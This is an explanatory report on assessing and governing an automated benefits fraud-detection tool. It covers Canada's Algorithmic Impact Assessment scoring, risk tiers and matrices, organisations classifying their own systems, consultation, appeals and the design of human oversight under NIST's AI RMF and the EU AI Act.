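Rating every group separately also has a drawback, because rates in small groups can vary widely by chance. In a group of 50 applicants, seven wrong flags would be 14%. Even if the true risk were 7%, chance would produce seven or more about 6% of the time. A city that rated 100 such groups could expect about six false alarms. Chance cannot plausibly explain 700 wrong flags among 5,000 newcomers, where a 7% risk would produce about 350. The city should report the size of each group with its rate, and look more closely at a small group with a red rating before drawing conclusions.

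### Canada's scoring system

Canada's federal government turns its judgements about impact into a score. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, departments must complete an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment (Government of Canada, 2025). It would therefore cover a tool like the city's, even though an officer makes the final finding of fraud.

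The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Its open licence lets others reuse it, so the city could try it. The last column of the table below contains invented scores for the fraud tool.

| Risk area | Some of the subjects | Questions | Maximum score | Fraud tool |
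|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, disadvantaged clients | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | Capabilities, who developed it | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | How well it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | The decision that it makes or supports | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | Rights, health, income, duration, reversibility | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | Personal information, security, bias | 16 | 55 | 30 |
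| Total | | 65 | 169 | 95 |

The total is the raw impact score. The fraud tool's 95 points are 56% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III.

| Level | Impact | Share of maximum | Points out of 169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% | 0–42 |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | 44–84 |
| III | High | 51–75% | 87–126 |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | 129–169 |

The bands are in whole percentages, so rounding determines the level of the few scores that fall between them, such as 85 points (50.3%).

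The directive attaches duties to each level. These were some of the main ones in its 2023 version.

| Level | Peer review | Public notice | Who may make the decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | None | The system alone | No special approval |
| II | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | The system alone | No special approval |
| III | At least one expert | Notice and a published description of the system | A person must make the final decision | The department's deputy head |
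| IV | At least two experts | Notice and a published description of the system | A person must make the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A person has to make the final decision at Level III, but not at Level II. Some duties apply at every level, including getting legal advice, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge decisions.

#### How mitigation can lower the level

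The mitigation questions cover consultations (up to 10 points) and measures for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy (up to 67). A department that scores at least 80% of the 77 available points (in practice, 62) can deduct 15% from its raw impact score.

Suppose the city scores 61. It gets no deduction, and its tool stays in Level III with 95 points. If it earns one more point for mitigation, its score becomes

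95 × 0.85 = 80.75,

which is 48% of the maximum and therefore Level II. A Canadian department in this position would no longer need a person to make the final decision. The extra point might come from a better privacy measure, which does nothing for an applicant who cannot pay the rent. The deduction applies to the whole score, whichever risk the department has reduced. A department could even consult nobody and still qualify, because the other measures are worth 67 points by themselves.

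Because the deduction is a percentage, it removes the most points from the highest scores. It can move systems with 129 to 149 points from Level IV to Level III, but only those with 44 to 49 points from Level II to Level I.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat partly protects against this kind of slippage. Only a new assessment with updated information can change a system's level, so a department can't lower it just by carrying out the duties attached to it. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before they put the system into service, then publish the second result. But if a department has added enough measures by then to reach 62 points, the new assessment may lower the system's level and remove some of the department's duties.

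#### What the score leaves out

Adding up points can also let mild answers offset a serious impact. A system with the maximum score for both Impact and Decision has 60 points. If it scored nothing in the other four areas, it would be in Level II, for moderate impact. A system with the maximum in those four areas would reach Level III without any points for Impact. Both cases are extreme, because a system that seriously affects people usually also handles personal data and scores points elsewhere, but they show that the level measures something broader than harm to people. Data questions are worth slightly more in total than impact questions.

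Missing information can also lower the score. The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for measures it cannot confirm, but not for risk questions, where an unknown answer adds the fewest points. If the fraud tool's developer refused to answer questions about its training data and the score fell from 95 to 83 as a result, the tool would move from Level III to Level II. NIST's advice to treat a supplier's obstruction as a sign of higher risk is much safer for applicants.

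Two published assessments show how the ratings work in practice. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage a workload of benefit claims gives a raw impact score of 30 and puts the model in Level I, which requires no peer review or public notice. The federal immigration department, IRCC (2023), assessed a system that finds patterns in large data sets and automates parts of the department's work. The system scored 52, which put it in Level II and required review by at least one outside expert. It scored 35 for mitigation and got no deduction.

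The two scores would be 18% and 31% of today's maximum, but the departments may have used versions with different maximums. The questionnaire has changed considerably. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists revisions section by section. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reported that the team in charge of the tool describes it as a work in progress. Comparisons between projects from different years should therefore use percentages and take into account which version each department used.

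Publication lets outsiders check a department's arithmetic and question its answers, but they cannot always verify those answers. For example, IRCC wrote that it might withhold the system's rules from the public to protect the integrity of the immigration system.

### Classifying a system by its consequences

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for bank examiners on 4 November 2026 that does not use a long questionnaire like Canada's. Under this framework, a bank may classify a system by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency" (how much power to act the bank gives the system), rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write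 internal drafts.

The same idea is useful for the city. Suppose it considers three arrangements:

- An advanced model gives officers a list of suspicious applications, and payments continue.
- The same model stops a payment as soon as it flags an application.
- A one-line rule stops every payment where a payslip is missing.

A classification by technical complexity would put the two uses of the advanced model in the same class and rate the payslip rule as low risk. But the list is the least risky in its consequences, and the payslip rule may be the riskiest if many honest applicants have lost a payslip.

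The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists more factors a bank could consider, including reversibility, effects on customers, data sensitivity and the system's connections to other systems. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. The framework gives an example of how to assign tiers but creates no enforceable requirements. It applies mainly to generative models and AI agents. For conventional models, which would include a scoring tool like the city's, the OCC refers examiners to separate guidance on model risk. In its bulletin on that guidance, the OCC (2026) said it and other agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI.

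Using human oversight as a factor in the classification is circular, because the classification also helps determine how much oversight a system gets. Suppose the city puts its tool in the highest tier because the tool stops payments without review. That tier requires an officer to approve every stop. This approval qualifies the tool for a middle tier, which requires only occasional checks. If the city then moves to occasional checks, the tool loses the oversight that qualified it for the middle tier.

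The city can avoid this by first rating the inherent risk, without assuming that officers will catch errors, and using that rating to choose the tier. It can then estimate the risk that remains after review and compare it with its tolerance. Good review might make the tool acceptable, but the city would still have to carry out the review. This order also protects the city if its officers turn out to miss many errors.

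### What risk matrices get wrong

Many organisations rate risks with a matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or a tier. Matrices are easy to understand, but they can rank risks in the wrong order.

The city can see this by measuring severity in weeks without benefit. Suppose its grid treats a likelihood of 5% to 10% as medium, anything above 10% as high, and a delay of two to eight weeks as moderate severity. A moderate delay is then rated red if its likelihood is high and amber if its likelihood is medium.

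| Risk | Likelihood | Delay | Colour | Average delay per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 2 weeks | Red | 0.22 weeks |
| B | 9% | 8 weeks | Amber | 0.72 weeks |

Risk B causes more than three times as much waiting as risk A, yet the city would deal with A first. This is because the grid puts two weeks and eight weeks in the same category, while A's slightly higher likelihood moves it into a higher likelihood category.

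In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox analysed this problem mathematically and found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that common harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to decisions that are worse than random. Many AI systems may well fit this pattern, with frequent small errors and rare disasters. Cox also argued that people cannot categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. One official might rate a wrong flag by its usual result, a late payment, while another might rate it by its worst, an eviction.

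Levine (2012) recommended logarithmic scales, on which each category covers a range several times as large as the one below it. These suit risks that differ greatly in size, such as evictions and late letters. Duijm (2015) suggested plotting risks on continuous scales, so that the difference between two weeks and eight stays visible. Both changes help with ranking, but not if the city's estimates are wrong or if it uses one average for newcomers and everyone else.

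Cox's comparisons also assume that risks should be ranked by likelihood multiplied by consequence. That is reasonable for financial losses, but for harms to people, an organisation may have good reasons to give extra weight to a rare but irreversible harm, in line with HUDERIA's attention to grave effects on a few people. It should state that weight in a written rule, because a reader can't tell from the matrix alone whether a rare harm was deliberately rated high.

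Any system of tiers loses some detail. In Canada's, for example, scores of 87 and 126 both lead to Level III. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes an expensive example from finance. In the early 2000s, investors and regulators treated all AAA-rated securities as low risk, whether they were ordinary corporate debt or complicated securities made by repackaging slices of other debt. The single category was convenient for dealers, investors, risk managers and regulators, so few of them had a reason to question it. More tiers would separate such different risks but create more boundaries to argue about. US federal agencies have chosen the simplest arrangement, a single category of "high-impact" AI that carries extra duties.

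### When organisations classify themselves

The people who know a system best are usually the ones who want to use it, so they have a reason to choose a lower tier. A higher one means more reviews, more delay and perhaps no system at all. A project team can lower its score without lying by choosing "moderate" whenever it is unsure whether an impact is moderate or high. A few such answers are enough to move a Canadian system from 87 points to 84.

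Because departments publish their results, outsiders could check whether many projects score just below a threshold and very few just above it. That pattern would suggest that teams were adjusting their answers, but it would not prove it. Some departments might have redesigned their systems to reduce the risk, which the thresholds should encourage.

New York City's law on automated tools for hiring and promotion leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. The city began to enforce the law, Local Law 144, in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. But the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including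 human judgement.

An employer can therefore conclude that its tool is outside the law because a recruiter gives interviews equal weight. Outsiders cannot easily check this. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, some may have used one that fell outside the definition, and others may have ignored their duties. The researchers could not tell these cases apart, because an employer that decides the law does not apply does not have to publish its reasons. The low number therefore strongly suggests that the public cannot tell who is complying, but it is only weak evidence of widespread violations.

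The city's enforcement had similar problems. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller reported that the responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, perhaps because job applicants rarely know how an employer has ranked them.

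Canada avoids part of this problem. Its directive covers even systems that only support a decision, so a department cannot leave the scheme by adding a human reviewer. Departments must also publish assessments for Level I systems, so outsiders can see a low rating and dispute it. Departments can still answer the questions too favourably or fail to complete the assessment, but an outsider who knows that a system exists can notice that its assessment is missing.

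### The case for tiers

Despite these faults, an organisation with many AI systems has to decide where to focus its effort. Suppose the city has 1,100 staff hours a year to assess 40 AI tools, ranging from the fraud tool to software that sorts photographs of potholes. Dividing the hours equally would give each tool 27.5 hours. If a proper assessment of a high-risk tool takes 150 hours, the fraud tool would get less than a fifth of the time it needs, while the pothole software would probably get far more than it needs.

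With tiers, the city could spend five hours screening each tool, or 200 hours altogether, and use the remaining 900 hours for full assessments of the six tools that looked most dangerous. The Council of Europe includes a triage step in HUDERIA so that the method does not become too much work for systems with little or no risk. If the early information shows that a system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, the team can stop there.

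The saving depends on the screening being roughly right. For most tools, it is probably enough to ask whether the system can stop someone's income, take away their home or deny them medical care, whether the person can undo the damage, and whether any group suffers much more than the average. The fraud tool would reach the top tier on these questions without a precise calculation.

The city should also check some of the tools that it did not select. Suppose three of the 34 lower-tier tools belong in the higher tier. If the city picks two of the 34 at random for a full assessment each year, it has a 17% chance of finding at least one of the three in the first year. The chance rises to about 61% over five years if each year's draw is from all 34. These assessments would take 300 hours a year, and they would give project teams a reason to rate their systems honestly, since any team might have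 to defend a low rating.

Random checks are all the more useful because a low rating can reduce contact with the people most likely to dispute it. In HUDERIA, the first risk analysis helps determine how much affected people take part in the assessment, and NIST accepts that engagement with potentially affected communities may vary with a system's risk. If the city wrongly rates the fraud tool as low risk, it may never speak to the newcomers who could explain why they would lose their homes after six weeks without benefit.

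## How affected people are consulted, informed and heard on appeal

NIST describes ways for people outside an organisation to comment on an AI system before the organisation deploys it, report problems and appeal against outcomes while it is running, and hear about errors the organisation finds. These all depend on people knowing that the system exists, but none of NIST's 72 subcategories expressly covers telling a person that AI played a part in a decision about them.

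NIST also leaves each organisation to decide who handles which task. The city with the fraud tool might divide the work like this.

| Route | AI RMF | What goes in | Who acts on it | What the city records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before deployment | Map 5.2, Govern 5.1, Govern 5.2 | Harms and benefits that applicants expect | The project team and the official who approves the tool | Each suggestion, the decision on it and the reason |
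| Notice | No specific subcategory | The tool's part in the decision and how to object | The housing office | The wording and date of each notice |
| Problem reports and appeals | Measure 3.3, Manage 4.1 | An applicant's evidence that a flag is wrong | An officer who can restart the payment | The type, number and results of appeals |
| News of incidents | Manage 4.3 | Errors that the city has confirmed | The team that runs the tool | The date, number of reports, severity and response |

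### Consultation in the AI RMF

Map 5.2 covers the staff and practices an organisation needs to engage regularly with "relevant AI actors" and use their feedback. In its Playbook, NIST suggests starting this engagement at the earliest stages of a project. At that point the city could still decide that a flag will not stop a payment. Once it had signed a contract and trained its officers, the same change would cost much more.

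Under Govern 5.1, an organisation collects and considers feedback from people outside the team that developed or deployed the system. The city could satisfy this by asking its own parking office for comments. Measure 1.3 mentions affected communities, but organisations consult them only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". The city can therefore decide for itself whether it needs to consult the people who live on the payments it stops.

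Govern 5.2 concerns building "adjudicated feedback" into a system, which implies that someone has decided which suggestions to accept. The record should include the suggestions the organisation rejected. Suppose a tenants' group asks the city to keep paying until an officer has confirmed a suspicion of fraud. The city refuses because it would lose money, but agrees to finish each check within a week. An entry reading "two meetings with tenants" would omit both the request and the refusal.

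### The Ada Lovelace Institute's procedure

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) sets out a much more detailed procedure. The institute, a British research organisation, designed it for the NHS AI Lab, which promoted AI in England's National Health Service. The Lab was planning a database of X-rays and other scans on which companies and researchers could train and test AI models. Anyone who wanted the data would first have to complete an impact assessment. According to techUK's *Event round-up*, the researchers developed the procedure from a literature review and twenty stakeholder interviews.

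A team applying for data first completes a questionnaire, which takes three to five hours. In it, the team describes the best and worst cases for its system, who might be harmed and how the team could prevent that harm. A data access committee then rejects applications that are very incomplete, are hard to understand or pose an unacceptable danger to patients or clinicians.

Every team that passes this check goes on to a workshop with members of the public. The Lab had suggested prioritizing some applications if there were too many. The Ada Lovelace Institute advised against this at first, because the committee would have to guess which projects were riskiest before any patient had commented on them.

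For the workshops, the Lab would pay a panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public, chosen from underrepresented groups that the algorithms were likely to affect. Between 8 and 12 panellists would attend each workshop. The developers would present their system and answer questions, and two independent experts would help the panellists judge it. A rapporteur would write an account of the discussion, and the panellists would check it.

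Choosing panellists deliberately makes a big difference. If the city picked ten of its 20,000 applicants at random after the tool's first year, there would be a 48% chance that none had been wrongly flagged (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48), and only about a 3% chance that any had lost a home because of a wrong flag.

The panellists could dispute the team's scenarios, identify further harms and comment on its plans to reduce them. The team would then revise its assessment, and the committee would compare the new version with the rapporteur's account. If the two differed significantly, the committee could order more work or refuse access to the data. The Lab would publish completed assessments, and teams would revisit them after major changes.

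The panellists could not order a change to the design or veto a project. Only two of the committee's 11 or more seats were reserved for patient representatives, although its deputy chair would also come from a patients' rights or civil society organisation. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that this might leave patients with too little power, and that there was "no guarantee" that the workshops would change any design. It wrote that participants would ideally return before deployment to judge whether the system should go ahead.

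### What happened in the NHS

The 2022 report sets out a design for the procedure and came out before the database existed. A trial began in spring 2022, according to slides by the research company Ipsos (2022). NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI* gives an existing collection of Covid-19 chest scans as an example of the data involved. It was last edited in February 2026 and still describes the assessment as "being trialled", although it calls the wider programme completed. The Lab ran from 2019 to 2024 with £143.5 million in funding, according to *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*.

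NHS England does not say how many workshops took place or whether any project changed as a result. The proposed procedure is carefully reasoned, but its publication is not evidence that it works.

### Whether participation changes designs

Some health projects give a little more evidence, mostly from the early stages of research. In *Patient and public involvement workshop to shape artificial intelligence-supported connected asthma self-management*, researchers consulted patients about the research agenda. The researchers had already chosen three possible uses of AI to discuss, based partly on earlier research into what patients wanted. Five of the patient and public contributors became co-authors.

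Patients in east London had a clearer effect on the questions researchers asked. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* reports that people with several long-term conditions were particularly interested in forecasting periods of wellness, whereas predictive models usually forecast disease. The researchers planned to use some of the contributors' priorities, but were still working out how to build patients' experience into their algorithms.

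Both teams had chosen to involve patients and write about it, so neither project shows how often developers consult affected people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews suggest that practice in health care varies widely. Organisations generally supported public involvement, but some lacked the money or struggled to recruit participants. One interviewee from a small company asked why people would want to talk to them.

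At least some people want to take part. In *Perceptions of anonymised data use and awareness of the NHS data opt-out*, all 30 people at a public workshop agreed that patients and the public should be involved in decisions about access to health data. But people who give up their time for such a workshop are probably keener than most to be involved.

### Consultation without power

Consultation can make a decision look more legitimate without giving the people consulted any power to change it. The city could hold a workshop, ignore what tenants said and later cite the workshop to answer its critics. The tenants might then be worse off than if they had not taken part. In comments on a draft of the AI RMF, the ACLU (2022), a US civil liberties organisation, argued that affected communities must have more than a "consultative" role. NIST still used the word "consulted" for these communities in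 Measure 1.3 of the final version.

In an earlier version of the Ada Lovelace Institute's procedure, applicants ran their own workshops. The institute gave the job to the Lab, partly because applicants might play down the panellists' concerns, which it called "participation washing". It also thought the organiser should be independent of the NHS, but the Lab was part of the NHS and its purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI.

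Consultation can be useful even when participants have no vote, though the city should not describe their attendance as consent. A parent could tell the city that a stopped payment also ends her child's free school lunches, which neither office had noticed. A good argument against giving a panel the final say is that a dozen unelected people cannot speak for 20,000 applicants or for taxpayers, but this does not justify letting the city ignore the panel. The city could promise in advance to answer each recommendation in writing and have elected councillors vote on any serious harm the panel identified.

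Affected people and their allies can also collect evidence without being invited to. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes how legal aid organisations and researchers in Missouri worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm for allocating care would affect 1,200 patients. In Spain, a nonprofit organisation telephoned women whose risk of gender-based violence had been assessed by an algorithm. The organisations responsible for the algorithms did not choose the questions. However, such work takes money and expertise, and public records requests sometimes produced only part of the information.

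### Notice

In some of these cases, the public, including critics, did not know what information the algorithm used. Canada's directive partly addresses this by requiring a plain-language notice for systems at Level II and above.

A useful notice from the city would arrive when the payment stops. It would say that a tool had flagged the application and that nobody had yet found fraud. It would also explain what information the tool had used, when an officer would check the file and how to appeal. A general statement on the website that the city "uses AI" would not tell a tenant why the rent money hadn't arrived.

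Suppose that only half of the 1,400 honest applicants with a flag know that a tool stopped their payment. Of those, 40% know how to appeal, and half of the people who know how actually do it. The city then receives

1,400 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 140 appeals from honest applicants.

If a notice told everyone about the tool and nothing else changed, the number would double to 280.

### What appeals can measure

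Measure 3.3 covers ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal, and the use of these reports and appeals in evaluating the system. NIST suggests analysing the rate, type and results of appeals, how many people take part and how many know they can, but it gives no typical rates for comparison. Its suggestion refers to appeals by "end users", who in the city are the benefits officers, whereas the city needs to count appeals by applicants.

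The same distinction matters in the State of Oregon's policy on its own use of AI. Under *Attachment E User Feedback* (2026), someone responsible for an AI tool should be able to say that if a person reports a problem, "a human will actually see it". For higher-risk uses, users must be able to refer problems to a human. This is a good test, but if the city applied it only to its officers, a flagged tenant would still have nobody to contact.

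The city's 140 appeals cover a tenth of its wrong flags. If the city judged the tool by appeals alone, it would miss the other 1,260, though officers should find many of these when they check the files. The city would also miss the 200 undetected frauds, because people who receive money they aren't owed have no reason to appeal.

The share of appeals that succeed can be just as misleading. Suppose that reviewers always reach the right answer, and that 30 fraudulent applicants appeal along with the 140 honest ones. The city reverses 140 of 170 flags, or 82%. If 120 fraudulent applicants appeal instead, it reverses 140 of 260, or 54%. In both cases 70% of the tool's flags are wrong. A fall in the reversal rate might therefore mean that the tool had improved, or that more fraudulent applicants had appealed.

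People who appeal may also differ from those who do not. Newcomers may be less likely to appeal because they don't know the rules, struggle with the language or fear trouble with the authorities. As a hypothetical example, 4% of wrongly flagged newcomers might appeal, compared with 16% of other wrongly flagged applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Wrong flags | Successful appeals | Actual rate of wrong flags | Rate visible from appeals |
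|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 5,000 | 700 | 28 | 14% | 0.6% |
| Everyone else | 15,000 | 700 | 112 | 4.7% | 0.7% |

If the city judged the tool by appeals, it would conclude that the tool treated newcomers slightly better than everyone else, even though they were three times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Feedback can also overrepresent strong opinions, and Microsoft's *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* warns designers that users with moderate views may not respond.

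A low number of complaints does not mean there are few problems, as New York City's law on hiring tools showed. A low number of appeals is therefore a poor target for managers, who could meet it by making the appeal form harder to find. The city would learn more by having an independent reviewer re-examine a random sample of the flagged applications that were not appealed. With 170 appeals, there would be 1,830 such applications. In a sample of 183, a tenth of the total, the reviewer would expect to find 126 honest applicants, which implies 1,260 honest applicants who did not appeal. The city could also call some of them to ask why.

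### News of incidents

A successful appeal normally helps only the person who made it, even if the same fault has harmed many others. Manage 4.3 addresses this by recommending that organisations tell affected communities about incidents and errors. NIST suggests keeping a database of reported errors and near misses that includes the date, number of reports, severity and response. It also suggests documenting how the organisation found each error, whether the error has been fixed and how the fix can reach everyone affected.

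Suppose that 35 of the 140 successful appeals involve photographed payslips that the tool misread. If this fault is equally common among the honest applicants who did not appeal, it has stopped another 315 payments. The city should act without waiting for those people to complain. It can search the flagged files for photographed payslips, have officers check those files first, and write to the applicants to explain the mistake. Someone who gets the money and the letter in week two can still pay the rent before the landlord starts eviction proceedings in week four.

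## How human oversight is specified

A complete specification of human oversight covers which outputs need oversight, who oversees them, and what authority, information, skill and time those people have. It also covers when they must act and who can switch the system off. A promise of "human review" in an impact assessment does not guarantee that reviewers have the power or time to correct an error. For example, if a tool misreads an applicant's payslip and their payment stops, they get the money back only if an officer has the power to restart the payment and the time to open the file.

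NIST divides human oversight among four subcategories, which cover roles (Govern 3.2), the proficiency of the people who work with a system (Map 3.4), the oversight process (Map 3.5), and the means of bypassing or deactivating the system (Manage 2.4).

### Roles and skills

Under Govern 3.2, an organisation has policies that "define and differentiate" the roles of people who work with AI and people who oversee it. NIST suggests separate proficiency standards and training for each role. For example, a benefits officer who works through the fraud tool's list of flags is using the tool, while someone who counts the flags by district and asks why one district has so many is overseeing it.

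One person can hold both roles, but the duties may conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfair hiring. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable, the manager cannot fully do both. The city would create the same conflict if it judged officers by how much fraud they stopped and also relied on them to release honest applicants.

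Map 3.4 covers what operators need to know. In the Playbook, NIST uses the example of doctors, who contribute their knowledge of medicine and probably do not need to learn data science. Benefits officers likewise need to know the housing rules well, along with the tool's weaknesses, such as its trouble with photographed payslips. NIST suggests developing certification procedures for operators, telling them which situations are beyond the system's limits, and including them in tests under conditions similar to real use. A trial with clean scans and no backlog would not show the city how its officers perform with a backlog in December.

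### Switching the system off

Manage 2.4 concerns the mechanisms and responsibilities needed to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. NIST's *Manage*, another chapter of the Playbook, lists situations in which this may be necessary, including a risk above the organisation's tolerance, a problem that the organisation lacks the capacity to fix, and an imminent risk that nobody can reduce in time.

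Superseding a system means bypassing it, which is often milder than switching it off. The city could bypass the automatic stop, so that payments continue while the tool still lists suspicious files, or it could deactivate the tool and have officers pick files by hand. NIST suggests setting the thresholds for both steps in advance and planning a backup. After either step, the organisation should preserve the evidence, look for the root cause and apply set criteria before using the system again.

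Whether anyone will be willing to turn off a tool depends partly on the backup. If payments depend on the tool's score, a manager has a good reason to leave it running even when it is faulty. The city should therefore pay by default when no score is available.

### Testing the overseers

Under Map 3.5, an organisation defines, assesses and documents its oversight processes. Assessment is the easiest to neglect, because a written procedure can look complete without it. In high-stakes settings, NIST considers it vital to evaluate whether oversight procedures are effective before deployment. It suggests checking oversight practices for "validity and reliability" and retesting them after extensive changes.

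For the city's reviewers, reliability would mean that two officers reach the same decision on the same file, and validity would mean that the decision is right. Suppose the city gives two officers the same 100 flagged files, after specialists have established that 70 of the applicants are honest. The officers would agree perfectly if they both confirmed every flag, which would be wrong for 70 people, or if they both cleared every flag, which would miss 30 frauds. Because officers can agree and still be wrong, the city needs to count both the honest applicants they confirm as frauds and the frauds they clear.

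The city should repeat the test if there is less time per file, a new screen or a new team, and whenever the developer updates the tool, even if the update makes it more accurate. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias becomes especially likely when a system works reliably, because people reasonably turn their attention to other tasks. The research they review on whether people can supervise AI systems has produced mixed results, so the city cannot simply adopt a success rate measured elsewhere.

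### In the loop, on the loop or fully automated

When an officer must approve each stop, an honest applicant who is wrongly flagged loses money only if the officer also makes a mistake, whereas under full automation nobody checks the flag.

Human-on-the-loop oversight protects people only if the overseer can act before the harm occurs. An officer who first opens the file in week six formally supervises the tool but cannot prevent the rent from being late.

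Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework*, a voluntary guide whose second edition came out in 2020, bases the level of human oversight on the probability and severity of harm. It describes three levels, called human-in-the-loop, human-over-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. A doctor who consults AI about a diagnosis but makes the final decision is in the loop. A driver who can change the route a satellite navigation system has planned is over the loop. A shop's automatic product recommendations can run without anyone in the loop, since a bad suggestion does little harm.

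The framework's matrix has four cells, which combine high or low probability of harm with high or low severity. Organisations may also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible, which it is not in high-speed financial trading. The city might rate a 7% chance of a wrong flag as low and the newcomers' 14% chance as high, which would put the two groups in different cells. But the possible loss of a home is severe for both groups, and a decision about rent can wait an hour for an officer, so both facts favour requiring an officer's approval before each stop.

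A system can also switch between arrangements from case to case. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a model proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance. If the set has only one answer, it takes effect automatically; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from the set. But the standard guarantee is an average over all cases, so the set could still omit the right answer more often for newcomers than for everyone else.

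### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it describes overseers' abilities more precisely than the AI RMF does. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes public authorities' decisions to grant or withdraw essential benefits, so it would probably cover the fraud tool if the city were in the EU. Article 14(4) lists five abilities for overseers, as appropriate and proportionate to the case.

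| Ability in Article 14(4) | Closest part of the AI RMF | What a benefits officer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Map 2.2, Map 3.4 | A list of the tool's known weaknesses, and counts of its errors |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Govern 3.2, Map 3.4 | Practice on files where the tool is wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Map 3.4 | The knowledge that seven in ten flagged applicants are honest |
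| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Map 3.5 | Power to clear a flag without asking a manager |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | Manage 2.4 | A way to suspend automatic stops while payments continue |

The Act is clearer about what an individual overseer must be able to do, and NIST gives more detail on testing oversight and on what happens after a shutdown. Neither specifies how long a review should take. An officer who understands automation bias could still have too little time to find the evidence against a flag. For one use, the remote identification of people from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

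Two standards projects may fill in some of the detail. One is ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which offers only guidance and is for organisations of all types. On 24 November 2025 the draft went to national standards bodies for a vote, and the German public enquiry ran until 16 February 2026. The Serbian and German standards bodies list it as a draft, so the city should not cite it as a finished standard.

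A separate European draft, prEN 18229-3, contains requirements as well as guidance. DIN, the German standards body, published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. DIN says the draft is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

### Conditions for effective oversight

A list of abilities does not explain why a trained officer with a stop button might still fail to prevent harm. Sterz and colleagues propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

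- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

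On this account, the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so the researchers summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They accept that all four conditions can be met to varying degrees, and leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting.

An officer who oversees payment software could lack causal power, epistemic access, self-control or the right intentions. If the officer's decisions have no effect on the software, the officer has no causal power, only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that does not work. An officer who sees a score of 0.83 but no documents lacks epistemic access. Exhaustion after the sixtieth file of the day can undermine self-control, and a bonus for stopped payments gives the officer the wrong intentions. More training would help very little with the lack of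 causal power or the bonus.

An officer who must justify each decision may take more care, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after every override may stop overriding. The city can reduce this risk by asking for an equally long explanation whether the officer confirms a flag or clears it.

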